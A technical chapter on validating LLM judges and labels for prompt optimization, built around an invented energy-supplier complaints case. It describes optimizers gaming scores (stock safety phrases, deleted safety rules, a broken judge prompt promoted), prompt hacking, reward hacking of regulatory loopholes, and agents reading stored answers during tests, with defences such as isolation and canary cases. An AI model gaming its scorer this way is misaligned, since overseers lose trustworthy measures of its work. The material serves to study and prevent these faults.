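Nobody has checked the labels or the LLM judge behind the energy supplier's score. Staff recorded the labels, which are used to apply penalties for misses and false alarms, only once and while doing other work. Nobody has compared the judge, whose grades break ties, with the company's own complaint handlers. Correcting a label or revising the judge's instructions can fix an error before the search, but if the error remains, the optimizer may start selecting prompts that benefit from it.

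The check has six steps.

1. Draw a random sample of items. Have at least two people who know the work label or grade each item independently, without seeing the stored label, the judge's grade or each other's answers. Slip in a few items twice.
2. Measure how well each person agrees with themselves on the repeats, and how well the people agree with each other.
3. Run the judge on the same items with the same rubric and measure its agreement with the people.
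4. Read the disagreements and decide who is right.
5. Repair whatever is at fault, which may be a label, the rubric, the judge's prompt or the choice of judge model.
6. Measure again on fresh items that played no part in the repair.

### Measures of agreement

Exact match is the share of items on which the judge gives the same grade as the person. Mean absolute error is the average distance between their grades. For N items, with y as the person's grade and ŷ as the judge's,

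EM = (number of items with ŷᵢ = yᵢ) / N

MAE = (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

Suppose the handlers grade four replies 4, 2, 2 and 4 on a five-point scale. One judge gives 5, 3, 3 and 5, and another gives everything a 3. Both have an exact match of zero and a mean absolute error of 1. The first judge grades every reply one point too high but ranks them correctly, while the second doesn't separate the better replies from the worse ones. The company has to look at the individual grades as well as these two averages.

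Two people can also agree by luck. If two handlers each mark 20 of 100 complaints urgent at random, they will agree on about 68 of them, because 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each mark. If the handlers agree on 88 complaints, kappa is 0.20 / 0.32, or about 0.63. A model that never marks anything urgent agrees with either handler on 80 complaints, but its kappa is 0. Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two graders.

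Kappa can mislead when nearly every item belongs in one category. Suppose a handler and the judge each call 95 of 100 replies courteous, and they agree on 92. They would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.16 even though exact match is 92%. The two measures are more informative together than either alone.

### How well people agree

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) carried out most of this procedure for ChatInvent, a research assistant at the drug company AstraZeneca. Five experts graded 30 of its answers, plus five repeats, on four criteria. When an expert saw the same answer twice, the two grades matched 82% of the time on average. Agreement between experts, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevancy, structure and staying within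 scope.

Some of the values are low because the categories are lopsided. By majority vote, the experts never failed an answer on relevancy or structure. On scope, the experts interpreted the rubric differently, and one marked a single answer as below target while another marked 13. No judge can agree closely with all the experts when they disagree this much, so the rubric needs work before the low values are attributed to the judge.

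For this reason, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, advise comparing how much a judge agrees with people to how much those people agree with each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge in the AstraZeneca study, agreed with the experts' majority vote more than the experts agreed with one another. This does not show that it is better than an expert, because a majority vote filters out individual mistakes and is easier to agree with.

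The disagreements were more informative than the averages. The judge was stricter than the experts in all seven cases where they differed on completeness, and more generous in all four where they differed on structure. In four of the completeness cases, the judge deducted marks because a table lacked one column. In two of these, the expert noted the same omission but still called the answer complete. The judge was applying the written instructions, while the expert was considering whether the answer was useful. The task owner has to decide which standard she wants.

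Granqvist and colleagues then added expert-graded examples to the judge's prompt, using 20 answers for tuning and the other ten for testing. Average alignment on the ten test answers rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where a matching grade counts as 1 and a half-step difference as 0.5. Each answer was graded on four criteria, so this is a net gain of five half-steps across 40 grades. Ten answers are too few to show how large the improvement really is.

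People's preferences can also be unstable. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that human verdicts on complex tasks were inconsistent for about a third of pairs. The repeated items in step 1 show whether this is a problem for a particular task.

### Errors in the complaint labels

The energy supplier's handlers re-mark 100 of the 600 labelled complaints without seeing the recorded labels, and the owner settles any differences. If six of the recorded labels turn out to be wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 12%, or about 17 to 75 of the 600 labels. A prompt that produced only correct labels would then appear to get about 6% of complaints wrong. If the staff's errors follow a pattern, a prompt that reproduces the pattern would score higher than the perfect one.

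The penalties make some label errors matter more than others. When an ordinary complaint is wrongly labeled "urgent", marking it correctly counts as a miss and loses 20 points. Only 40 of the 200 complaints in the selection set are labeled "urgent", so the handlers can check them all.

An urgent complaint mislabeled "not urgent" has a smaller effect on the score, but it favors prompts that overlook emergencies. A prompt that correctly marks the complaint as urgent loses one point for a false alarm, while a prompt that misses it loses nothing. These errors are also harder to find because they are scattered among 160 complaints. The handlers can first check the complaints that mention gas, smoke, heating or illness, then a random sample of the rest in case some dangerous ones use other words.

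### Judge errors in working systems

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes judge errors in prompt-optimization loops that ran for several months on commercial contracts, legal compliance and code quality. In the main loop, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a third grades the draft. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies the changes. A second loop rewrites an LLM judge's prompt to bring the judge's grades closer to reference grades.

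The ten test suites had 9 to 100 cases each. For the compliance suites, human reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke the rules, which words broke them and why. For the free-form contract tasks, an LLM judge decided whether each output met a written requirement.

The September 2026 report has serious limits as evidence. It is one author's account of internal systems, with no public data to check it against. All the models belong to one family, the figures come from single runs, and most suites have fewer than 20 cases. Wahi also recorded failures as they turned up during other work. The report can show that a type of failure occurs, but not how common it is.

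The judge's clearest errors were overly high scores for tidy code. One program kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash it under load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while the human expert gave it 1. Another program contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and described the error handling as defensive. It had identified the relevant code but misjudged what it did, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

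In other cases, the judge misjudged severity. One contract clause contained an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The system under test flagged the illegal term, but the judge failed the system for not flagging the semicolon. A complaints judge could make the same mistake by deducting more for a missing greeting than for a missing emergency number.

Judges also penalized correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. In one case, the system and the human reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The system explained that the contractor could not control the outcome, while the reviewer had written that the agreement was the wrong type of contract. The judge failed the system's answer because it lacked a standard phrase.

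A similar problem affected a simpler measure that compared the words the system quoted with those the reviewer had marked. The score was the number of words found in both passages divided by the number found in either, and an answer needed at least 0.5 to pass. If the reviewer marks a 30-word sentence and the system quotes only the 12 words that matter, the score is 12/30, or 0.4, and a correct answer fails. Some faults were outside the grading, such as an import program that inverted labels and a parser that turned unreadable grades into a 3.

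### Errors caused by the form of the question

A judge's verdict can depend on details unrelated to the reply, such as the order in which answers appear. Feng and colleagues had judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts for 76% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 25%. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. A company that uses pairwise comparisons can run both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties, but this doubles the cost.

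Grading one reply at a time avoids this problem but has others. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed only the judge's instructions. On one set of 2,780 responses, listing the grades from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores. Replacing the numbers with letters changed 18%. Adding a reference answer marked as worth 5 changed 46%, though some of those changes may be improvements. GPT-4o is an old model, but the company can repeat the test on a current judge. It has to keep the same layout throughout the search.

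A more demanding test is to reverse one of the criteria. If the rubric rewards a reply for mentioning the emergency line, the tester changes it to reward leaving the line out, and the verdicts should reverse. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes this experiment on medical conversations, where verdicts reversed in only 16.8% of the pairs involving the open model Gemma and 32.2% of those involving LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty even after a manual check. But a judge that keeps most of its verdicts under an opposite rubric is probably grading something other than what the rubric specifies.

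### Six attempts to improve a judge

When the judge and people disagree, the obvious fix is to clarify the rubric. Wahi tried this on a judge that graded 54 directories of code from 1 to 5. The number of matching directories in the table is calculated from the percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact match | Directories matched (of 54) | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
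| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum grade for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum grade for a related fault in interfaces | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric produced no gain in exact match. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric's wording but made the judge write its rationale before its score, and exact match rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. A plausible explanation is that a language model writes its output in order, so a rationale written after the score can't influence the score and can only justify it.

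The gain is five directories over round 5 and three over the original rubric. With single runs, a difference this small could be partly luck. Nobody tested the original rubric with the rationale first.

Senior engineers graded only 15 of the 54 directories. For the other 39, Wahi took the reference grades from a model tuned until it came within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. Most of the table therefore measures agreement with another model, and the new order may have brought the judge closer to that model but not to people.

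Asking for the rationale first takes little effort and is worth trying, but it needs its own test. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) compared several rubrics for medical conversations, using five judges from three companies. Verdicts agreed least with physicians' when the judges used the official grading instructions, which put the explanation before the verdict. Those instructions differ from the others in other ways too, so this result doesn't contradict Wahi's.

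In their main experiment, they found the rubric clauses on which the five judges disagreed most and had a language model clarify them, without using any human grades. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither type of agreement met the standard for improvement they had set in advance.

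A panel of judges can therefore agree more with each other without becoming more accurate. Feng and colleagues likewise report that judges that first wrote their own rubric were more consistent, but consistent judges may still disagree with people. The company needs human grades to know whether a clearer rubric has improved its judge.

### Fresh items for the second measurement

Wahi's judge matched the human grades on 80% of the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of all 54. A score of 80% on 15 items, or 12 correct, is itself very uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, is

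(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.80, n = 15 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is (0.928 ± 0.240) / 1.256, or about 55% to 93%. A judge that gets 12 of 15 items right could therefore be right little more than half the time in general, even if none of those items had been used for tuning. Here the 15 directories were used for tuning, which makes the 80% figure less reliable because tuning favours prompts that happen to suit them.

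If the 12 matches are among the 28 in the full set, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 directories, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, which probably explains part of it. But the source of the grades also seems to have changed at the same time, from engineers to a model, and the figures can't separate the two effects.

Thirty items can be too few to measure how well an LLM judge agrees with an expert. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) compares LLM judges with a legal expert on 30 documents about European human-rights cases. Some judges reached what researchers usually call fair agreement, but the confidence intervals were too wide for that result to be reliable.

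### Why overall agreement can hide bad choices

A judge can agree well with people overall and still choose badly between prompts. Overall agreement depends partly on how hard the complaints are. If one complaint leads to good replies and another to poor ones, a judge that scores the first set higher will agree with people. But every candidate prompt is tested on the same complaints, so the search depends on telling apart different replies to the same complaint. In this invented example, prompts X and Y each produce one reply to each of three complaints, and each reply is graded from 0 to 100.

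| Complaint | People's grades for X and Y | Judge's grades for X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Billing question | 90 and 80 | 80 and 85 |
| Heating failure | 60 and 50 | 55 and 60 |
| Disputed debt | 30 and 20 | 30 and 35 |

The correlation between the two sets of grades is 0.95, where 1 is perfect, yet people prefer X every time and the judge prefers Y every time.

Landesberg (2026) measured the problem in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. GPT-5 graded four answers to each question from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these grades with reference scores released with the data, treating the reference scores as imperfect stand-ins for true quality. The correlation over all answers was 0.47. Subtracting each question's average from its grades lowered the correlation to 0.27, because 74%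 of the variation in the judge's grades and 81% of the variation in the reference scores lay between questions.

To see what this meant for choosing, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible gain the judge captured:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

The judge's choices achieved 21% of the possible improvement in average reference score over random choices. For example, if random choices averaged 70 points and the best possible choices averaged 80, the judge's choices would average about 72. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

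Ties were one reason. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available grades and gave equal grades to about two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same question. A different judge may not help. Across the three judge models in *The Format is the Filter* (2026), the scoring format accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in measures of this kind, and the choice of judge for under 0.5%.

Asking GPT-5 directly which of two answers was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. The 7,000 pairs tested included 500 in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which inflates the recovery figures. In a stricter test that used four answers and counted tokens, comparing every pair did worse than grading each answer separately. Rescaling the grades to match the reference scores more closely did not help either, because it leaves their order unchanged.

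Better judges choose better answers. On 500 of the questions, GPT-5.2 had an overall correlation of 0.87 and a recovery of 69%, compared with 0.31 and 19% for Llama-3.3-70B. But for all five judges tested, correlation was lower within questions than overall. Easy comparisons can inflate both overall correlation and recovery. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, although it was no better at separating good answers from slightly better ones.

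Choosing a prompt is somewhat easier than choosing an answer because an optimizer averages grades over many complaints, so a judge's random errors partly cancel out. A judge that is unreliable on single replies may still rank prompts well. But if it grades long or polished replies too generously, it will consistently favour prompts that produce them, and averaging won't remove that bias. Errors on single replies matter more in GEPA, which also compares prompts example by example.

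The comparisons are likely to get harder as a search goes on, because the surviving prompts become more alike. In Feng and colleagues' tests, judges were about three times as inconsistent when all the answers came from one model as when they came from models of very different ability. The company should therefore test its judge on replies that several reasonable prompts produce for the same complaints, and leave out obviously bad replies.

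### Criteria that change during grading

All these measurements rely on people knowing what they want before they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often do not. Nine practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each. While it runs, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool picks the checks that best match those marks.

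As the participants graded more outputs, they changed their criteria, and some went back to change earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them found rules that were missing from the prompt. A participant who had started with the criteria later said everyone should look at 20 examples first.

A study of nine volunteers, who worked for up to 40 minutes and mostly on a task the researchers had supplied, can't show how common this is. But there is good reason to expect it, because a rubric is general and outputs include cases its writer didn't foresee. Suppose the complaints rubric forbids promises the company may not keep, and a reply includes the sentence "We will do our best to reach you today." The handlers may not realize they disagree about whether this is a promise until they see it.

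Graders should read some outputs before they write the rubric, and expect to revise it. When they change a criterion, they need to regrade the earlier items, or the sample will mix two standards. Recording the rubric version with each grade makes such mixtures easy to find.

When graders revise the rubric, they could change it to favour replies they like. Hiding which prompt produced each reply reduces this risk, as does recording the reason for each change. Once the search starts, the rubric has to stay fixed so that scores from different rounds remain comparable. If the finalists reveal a criterion that nobody had considered, the owner can add it and regrade every finalist and the seed prompt under the new version.

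Involving people in choosing the criteria did help in a separate test of EvalGen. On product descriptions, checks based on criteria that people had chosen caught 73% of the bad outputs, compared with 49% for a fully automatic method, and both rejected 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, both caught only a third of the bad outputs.

The energy supplier's two handlers and compliance officer agree on the rubric using 20 recent complaints from outside the labelled 600, so the held-out set stays untouched. They then compare replies from the seed prompt and a sensible rewrite on 80 other recent complaints, and agree on the better reply for 60 of them. The judge gives that reply the higher grade in 45 of the 60 cases, or 75%, with a 95% interval of 63% to 84%. It ties six pairs and gets nine wrong, giving the longer reply the higher grade in seven of those nine.

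The owner accepts this judge as a tie-breaker because the safety rules and the penalties for wrong marks apply first, but she would not let it choose the prompt alone. She also limits replies to 150 words and keeps the same rubric and judge model version for the whole search.

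## How a search exploits faults in the score

The energy supplier's score still has faults. When the judge disagreed with the staff, it usually preferred the longer reply, and some of the 600 labels are probably wrong. These errors affect a search only where they favour some candidate prompts over others.

### Errors that change the ranking

Let g(p) = Ĵ(p) − J(p), the amount by which a prompt's average score exceeds the true quality of its outputs. The difference in score between two prompts is then

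Ĵ(p) − Ĵ(q) = [J(p) − J(q)] + [g(p) − g(q)]

The difference between two candidate prompts' scores is the real difference in quality plus the difference in error. A constant error cancels. Scores that are too high on billing questions also cancel, as long as the excess is the same whatever the reply says, because every candidate answers the same complaints. An error that depends on something the prompt can change, such as the length of replies, does not cancel.

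Suppose a judge passes every good reply, 10% of bad replies without the phrase "your safety is our priority", and 50% of bad replies with it. Two prompts each lead to good replies for 70% of complaints, but only one tells the model to include the phrase every time.

Plain prompt: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.73

Phrase prompt: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.85

The phrase raises the score from 73% to 85% without improving the replies. A plain prompt would need to produce good replies to more than 83% of complaints to score above 85%. A prompt with the phrase would score 75% even if it produced good replies to only half of the complaints, and would still beat the plain prompt, which produces good replies to 70% of them.

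A check of the judge before the search can easily miss this fault. If only 2% of the bad replies in the check contain the phrase, the judge passes 10.8% of bad replies overall, which looks much like 10%. After the search, every reply contains the phrase and the judge passes half of the bad ones. Wahi makes the general point that a class of errors can be too rare to affect the calibration figures and still dominate the optimized system's behaviour.

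The optimizer can exploit the fault without detecting it. If one of 50 candidates happens to include the phrase, it gets the highest score, and a method like APE returns it. Methods that show the language model earlier scores or the judge's comments can exploit the fault further, since the next candidates are likely to imitate whatever scored well. Research on reward models, which are trained to score outputs, describes the same process. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) attributes reward hacking to scores that rely on features correlated with quality, such as length, so that score and quality diverge as optimization continues.

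### Three incidents in working systems

Wahi's report on contract and code review describes an optimizer exploiting a fault in the score, though nobody outside can check the report. In one task, an LLM judge compared the system's explanation of a contract problem with a human reviewer's, and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

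Some of the explanations that failed at first may have been correct, because this judge also failed good answers that lacked a standard phrase. The two scores behind the 57-point rise, 23.1% and 80.0%, also may not be comparable, because the number of explanations graded probably changed between the two measurements. A set needs at least 65 cases to give both percentages, and the suites that graded explanations had at most 19 cases each.

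In another incident, the fault was in a label. The program that imported the reviewers' decisions labelled a clause compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing from its record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. It gave this label to an agreement that lacked tax clauses its jurisdiction requires. The system correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimizer then treated the report as an error and deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which improved the score but made the system worse at its job.

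The same thing could happen to the energy supplier. Suppose the selection set contains just one complaint about a carbon monoxide alarm, and its label wrongly says "not urgent". A prompt with a rule that marks alarm complaints as urgent loses one point on it, and deleting the rule regains the point. If the rule is deleted and one in 200 new complaints is about such an alarm, the company will miss about 45 of them in thirty days. A second alarm complaint with the correct label would have protected the rule, because deleting it would have lost 20 points.

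In the remaining incident, an optimizer was rewriting an LLM judge's prompt to bring its grades closer to human grades. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose that lacked the expected grades. The parser, which extracts grades from the judge's output, silently entered a 3 for every grade it could not find. The original judge had given scattered 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 was closer to the human grades on average. The mean absolute error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program promoted the broken prompt as the winner.

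A default that looks cautious can have the same effect. Suppose the energy supplier's parser records "urgent" whenever it can't read a mark. A prompt that produces only gibberish would get 160 false alarms on the 200 selection complaints, for a penalty of 160. The seed prompt gets 36 marks wrong. If ten of those are misses and 26 are false alarms, its penalty is 226, so the prompt that produces gibberish would score better. The rules on money and safety wording might not exclude it either, since an unreadable reply contains no promises.

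Wahi gives two incompatible accounts of how the broken judge prompt was caught. In the description of the incident, the program promoted the prompt and only a human audit caught it. But the incident also appears in a table of 13 automatic rejections and reversals, and the accompanying text describes all 13 as bad promotions that did not happen. A later check may have rejected a similar change, but Wahi does not mention such a check. The table is therefore poor evidence that automatic checks would have stopped this prompt.

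### PrefPO and prompt hacking

Even when a score contains no error, a search can raise it in ways the owner would not want. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) studied what they call prompt hacking, in which a prompt imposes tighter limits than the task requires so that the outputs are more likely to pass. For example, an optimizer might change "at least 50 sentences" to "exactly 65 sentences", or cut a 300-word limit to 200.

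PrefPO, their own optimizer, keeps a pool of prompts. In each of 15 rounds, it picks two at random and runs both. Without seeing the prompts, a language model compares the outputs against criteria written in ordinary language, chooses the better one, and explains what was wrong with the other. The model then uses this explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool. In the main experiments, GPT-5 made the comparisons and rewrites, and the target model was the older GPT-4o.

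On nine reasoning tasks with labelled examples, PrefPO averaged 87.5% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for MIPROv2, 87.0% for GEPA and 85.0% for TextGrad, which, like ProTeGi, revises prompts using written criticism. PrefPO can also run without labels, but its average then fell to 83.9%. Most of that drop came from three tasks, including one about ambiguous pronouns, where accuracy fell from 82% to 68%. GPT-5 probably could not identify the correct answers on that task without the labels.

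Singhal and colleagues tested for prompt hacking on 148 requests that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. Each request had conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a required closing phrase. PrefPO and TextGrad then rewrote each request separately, without labels. A variant, PrefPO-Minimal, also told the model to make as few changes as possible.

GPT-4.1 measured prompt hacking by comparing each prompt with the criteria and judging whether the prompt added unnecessary restrictions on structure or format. Restrictions on subject matter did not count, nor did restrictions that followed logically from the criteria, such as a ban on the word "cat" when the criteria forbid the letter "c". The final label for each prompt was the majority result of three judgments.

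| | Original requests | TextGrad | PrefPO | PrefPO-Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that passed every check in all 20 runs | None, by selection | 84.5% | 82.4% | 75.7% |
| Prompts flagged for hacking | 12.8% | 85.8% | 37.2% | 31% |
| Length compared with the original | 1 | 14.7 times | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Increase in repetition, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.012 |

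TextGrad and PrefPO passed at similar rates, with widely overlapping confidence intervals, but the judge flagged more than twice as many of TextGrad's prompts. The difference between the flag rates is more reliable than the exact rates, and Singhal and colleagues also advise readers to focus on relative differences. The judge flagged 12.8% of the original requests, before any optimization. One request for business ideas for developing regions asked for an answer in English, which the judge treated as a possible hack because the criteria did not mention a language. Singhal and colleagues did not have people check the verdicts, although the judge's three votes usually agreed.

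Length probably explains part of the difference. One unnecessary restriction is enough to fail a prompt, so a prompt 15 times as long as the original has many more chances to fail. In one case, the task was to write a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, ending with a fixed sentence. TextGrad's prompt had 4,002 characters. It banned apostrophes, quotation marks and accented letters, and told the model to check the character code of the final question mark. PrefPO's prompt had 350 characters and PrefPO-Minimal's had 302. All three prompts passed every time.

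A flagged prompt may still have a correct score, since a text of exactly 65 sentences does contain at least 50. But the extra restrictions rule out other outputs, some of which may be better. Singhal and colleagues argue that prompt hacking lowers the quality of responses, but they did not measure this loss. Their 86% is therefore a rate of unnecessary restrictions, not of false gains.

Such restrictions could still matter in the complaints case. The energy supplier rejects replies of more than 150 words, so a prompt that demands fewer than 80 will always satisfy the rule. If the gas-leak instructions take 60 words, the model has fewer than 20 left for the customer's question. Because the judge is used only to break ties, an incomplete answer would lower the score only if there were a tie and the judge detected the omission.

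Repetition also varied on the nine reasoning tasks, where recurring three-word sequences made up 34% of those in MIPROv2's prompts, compared with 1.4% in PrefPO's. MIPROv2's demonstrations probably account for some of this, since examples in a common format repeat words. Sixteen staff at the company that developed PrefPO graded ten pairs of prompts from the other test for readability, quality of specification and ease of maintenance. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.60, but agreement among the graders was poor (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17).

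Singhal and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower rate of hacking. Comparing two outputs may lead to more cautious edits than criticizing one, and excesses may accumulate less because PrefPO rewrites only the losing prompt. They did not test either explanation separately. PrefPO-Minimal provides some direct evidence about restraint. Asking for minimal changes lowered the hacking rate by about six points, but the pass rate fell by nearly seven.

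### Prompt search compared with weight training

Reward hacking can happen in prompt search as well as in weight training, which changes a model's parameters. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that context and repeated feedback can alter a model's outputs even when its parameters stay the same. Researchers disagree about whether weight training is more prone to reward hacking than prompt search.

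The main evidence for this comes from Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated sets of rules that contain loopholes. Thirty-two are based on real regulations, such as drug-patent law, with later amendments removed. The other 40 contain loopholes they planted, half in realistic settings and half in fictional worlds. A language model wrote plans to achieve the best outcome under each set of rules, without being told to look for loopholes, and a simulator scored the plans. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the program added a rule against it.

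Reinforcement learning used the scores to update the model's parameters. Three other methods had the same number of attempts but did not change the parameters. The table shows the share of known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Prompt with a growing list of closed loopholes | 43% | 46% | 51% |
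| EvoPrompt, an evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real regulations, tied with EvoPrompt on the realistic planted set, and trailed two other methods on the fictional one. A model trained with reinforcement learning only on the real regulations later beat models trained directly on the planted sets by more than 15 points. That margin would put it ahead of every method in the table, but it comes from the best of several saved versions of the model.

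Liu and colleagues also report a 25-fold gap in score between reinforcement learning and one of the other methods, but it comes from a single example about social-media engagement. The comparison is also only a loose guide to prompt optimizers, because repeated sampling doesn't change the prompt and the growing-list method only gives the model a list of closed loopholes. EvoPrompt is closer to the optimizers described earlier, but on the real regulations an LLM judge rated its plans much less feasible than those from reinforcement learning, at 1.9 against 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 4.

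One argument for expecting more hacking from training is that it can move a model's behaviour further from the starting point, into areas where nobody has checked the score. Wahi examines this argument with a standard measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

d = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability of output y before optimization and π(y) is its probability afterwards. If the score's errors all lie within a range of width M, the average error can change by at most M√(d/2), so a small distance d limits the damage. A large d allows more damage but does not show that any has happened.

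Wahi illustrates this with three equally likely outputs, all worthless. The score correctly gives 0 to two of them but wrongly gives 1 to output 2.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 (overrated) | Output 3 | Distance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Change A | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Change B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Change A moves about 20 times as far as change B, but away from the overrated output. Under the formula, A can change the average error by up to 0.37 and B by up to 0.08. A actually lowers it by 0.18, and B raises it by 0.07. A search that could choose only between the start and A would keep the start. If it could also reach B, it would choose B and get a higher score for worthless work.

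In a second calculation, with five outputs, Wahi uses a method limited to small, structured changes as a stand-in for prompting. When the score is too high for the most common output, this method lowers true quality from 0.31 to 0.04 while the score reaches 0.87. When the score is too high for rare outputs instead, the same method gives a true quality of 0.60, while choosing the best of about 4,000 samples gives close to 0.10. The probabilities are invented, so these results can't show how often either situation occurs with real models, but they do show that distance alone does not determine which method is more exposed to faults in the score.

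Wahi accepts that if training can produce every behaviour that prompting can, training's worst possible error is at least as large as prompting's. But training may never reach that error, and a prompt can ask for an exploit directly. Limiting the number of edits doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, as the few sentences about honey and dolphins showed. The energy supplier will learn more by finding out what its judge overrates, and how easily a prompt can produce it, than by relying on the fact that it isn't training a model.

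### Defences against each fault

Strict parsing would have prevented the gutted judge prompt from winning. When the program can't read an output, it should record a failure and never substitute a plausible grade. The energy supplier adds a 20-point penalty for every unreadable mark, so a prompt that produces only gibberish now has a penalty of 4,000. The program should also count format failures separately, because they can hide correct answers. In another of Wahi's incidents, a new prompt made the system return its answers as a list when the scoring code expected a single object. The answers were correct, but the code crashed, which either halted the run or produced a pass rate of zero. Before running the full evaluation, Wahi's current system checks that each revised prompt is readable and keeps the required output format.

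Label audits have to continue during the search. A random sample of 100 from the 600 labelled complaints has only a one-in-six chance of including the mislabelled alarm complaint. A keyword search for terms such as "gas" or "smoke" would also miss it if the customer wrote only that the carbon monoxide alarm kept going off. But a deleted safety rule is easy to notice, so whenever the optimizer removes or weakens one, a complaint handler should read the complaints that prompted the change and check their labels before the search continues.

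Agents have also found stored answers during tests. In one of Wahi's suites, runs in which this happened scored 100%, compared with 68.1% in an isolated environment. An isolated environment gives the agent only what it will have in real use, and keeps out reference answers and earlier results. This works better than telling the agent not to look, because the agent then has no way to get the answers.

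A canary case, which no system can pass without access to the expected answer, can reveal a leak that the isolation missed. Wahi discovered the idea by accident, when a badly written case in a suite of 47 required the system to report the full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, so the perfect scores were a sign that something was wrong. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately, and a pass leads to an investigation before anyone relies on the results.

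A task with only two possible labels needs a different design. If the energy supplier labels an obvious gas leak "not urgent", a poor prompt could produce the same label without access to the answers. The supplier instead writes a fictional complaint and stores a random eight-digit number with its reference answer. The number appears nowhere in the complaint, so a reply that contains it almost certainly came from someone or something with access to the stored answer.

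The company leaves this case out of the main score and the feedback to the optimizer so that the search gains nothing by passing it. Wahi also warns that a pass suggests cheating but does not prove it, since a coincidence or a bug in the scoring code can cause one. A fail is even weaker evidence that the system is not cheating, because a system that uses stored answers selectively could fail too. This canary also would not reveal the phrase about safety, which exploits the judge without access to the answers.

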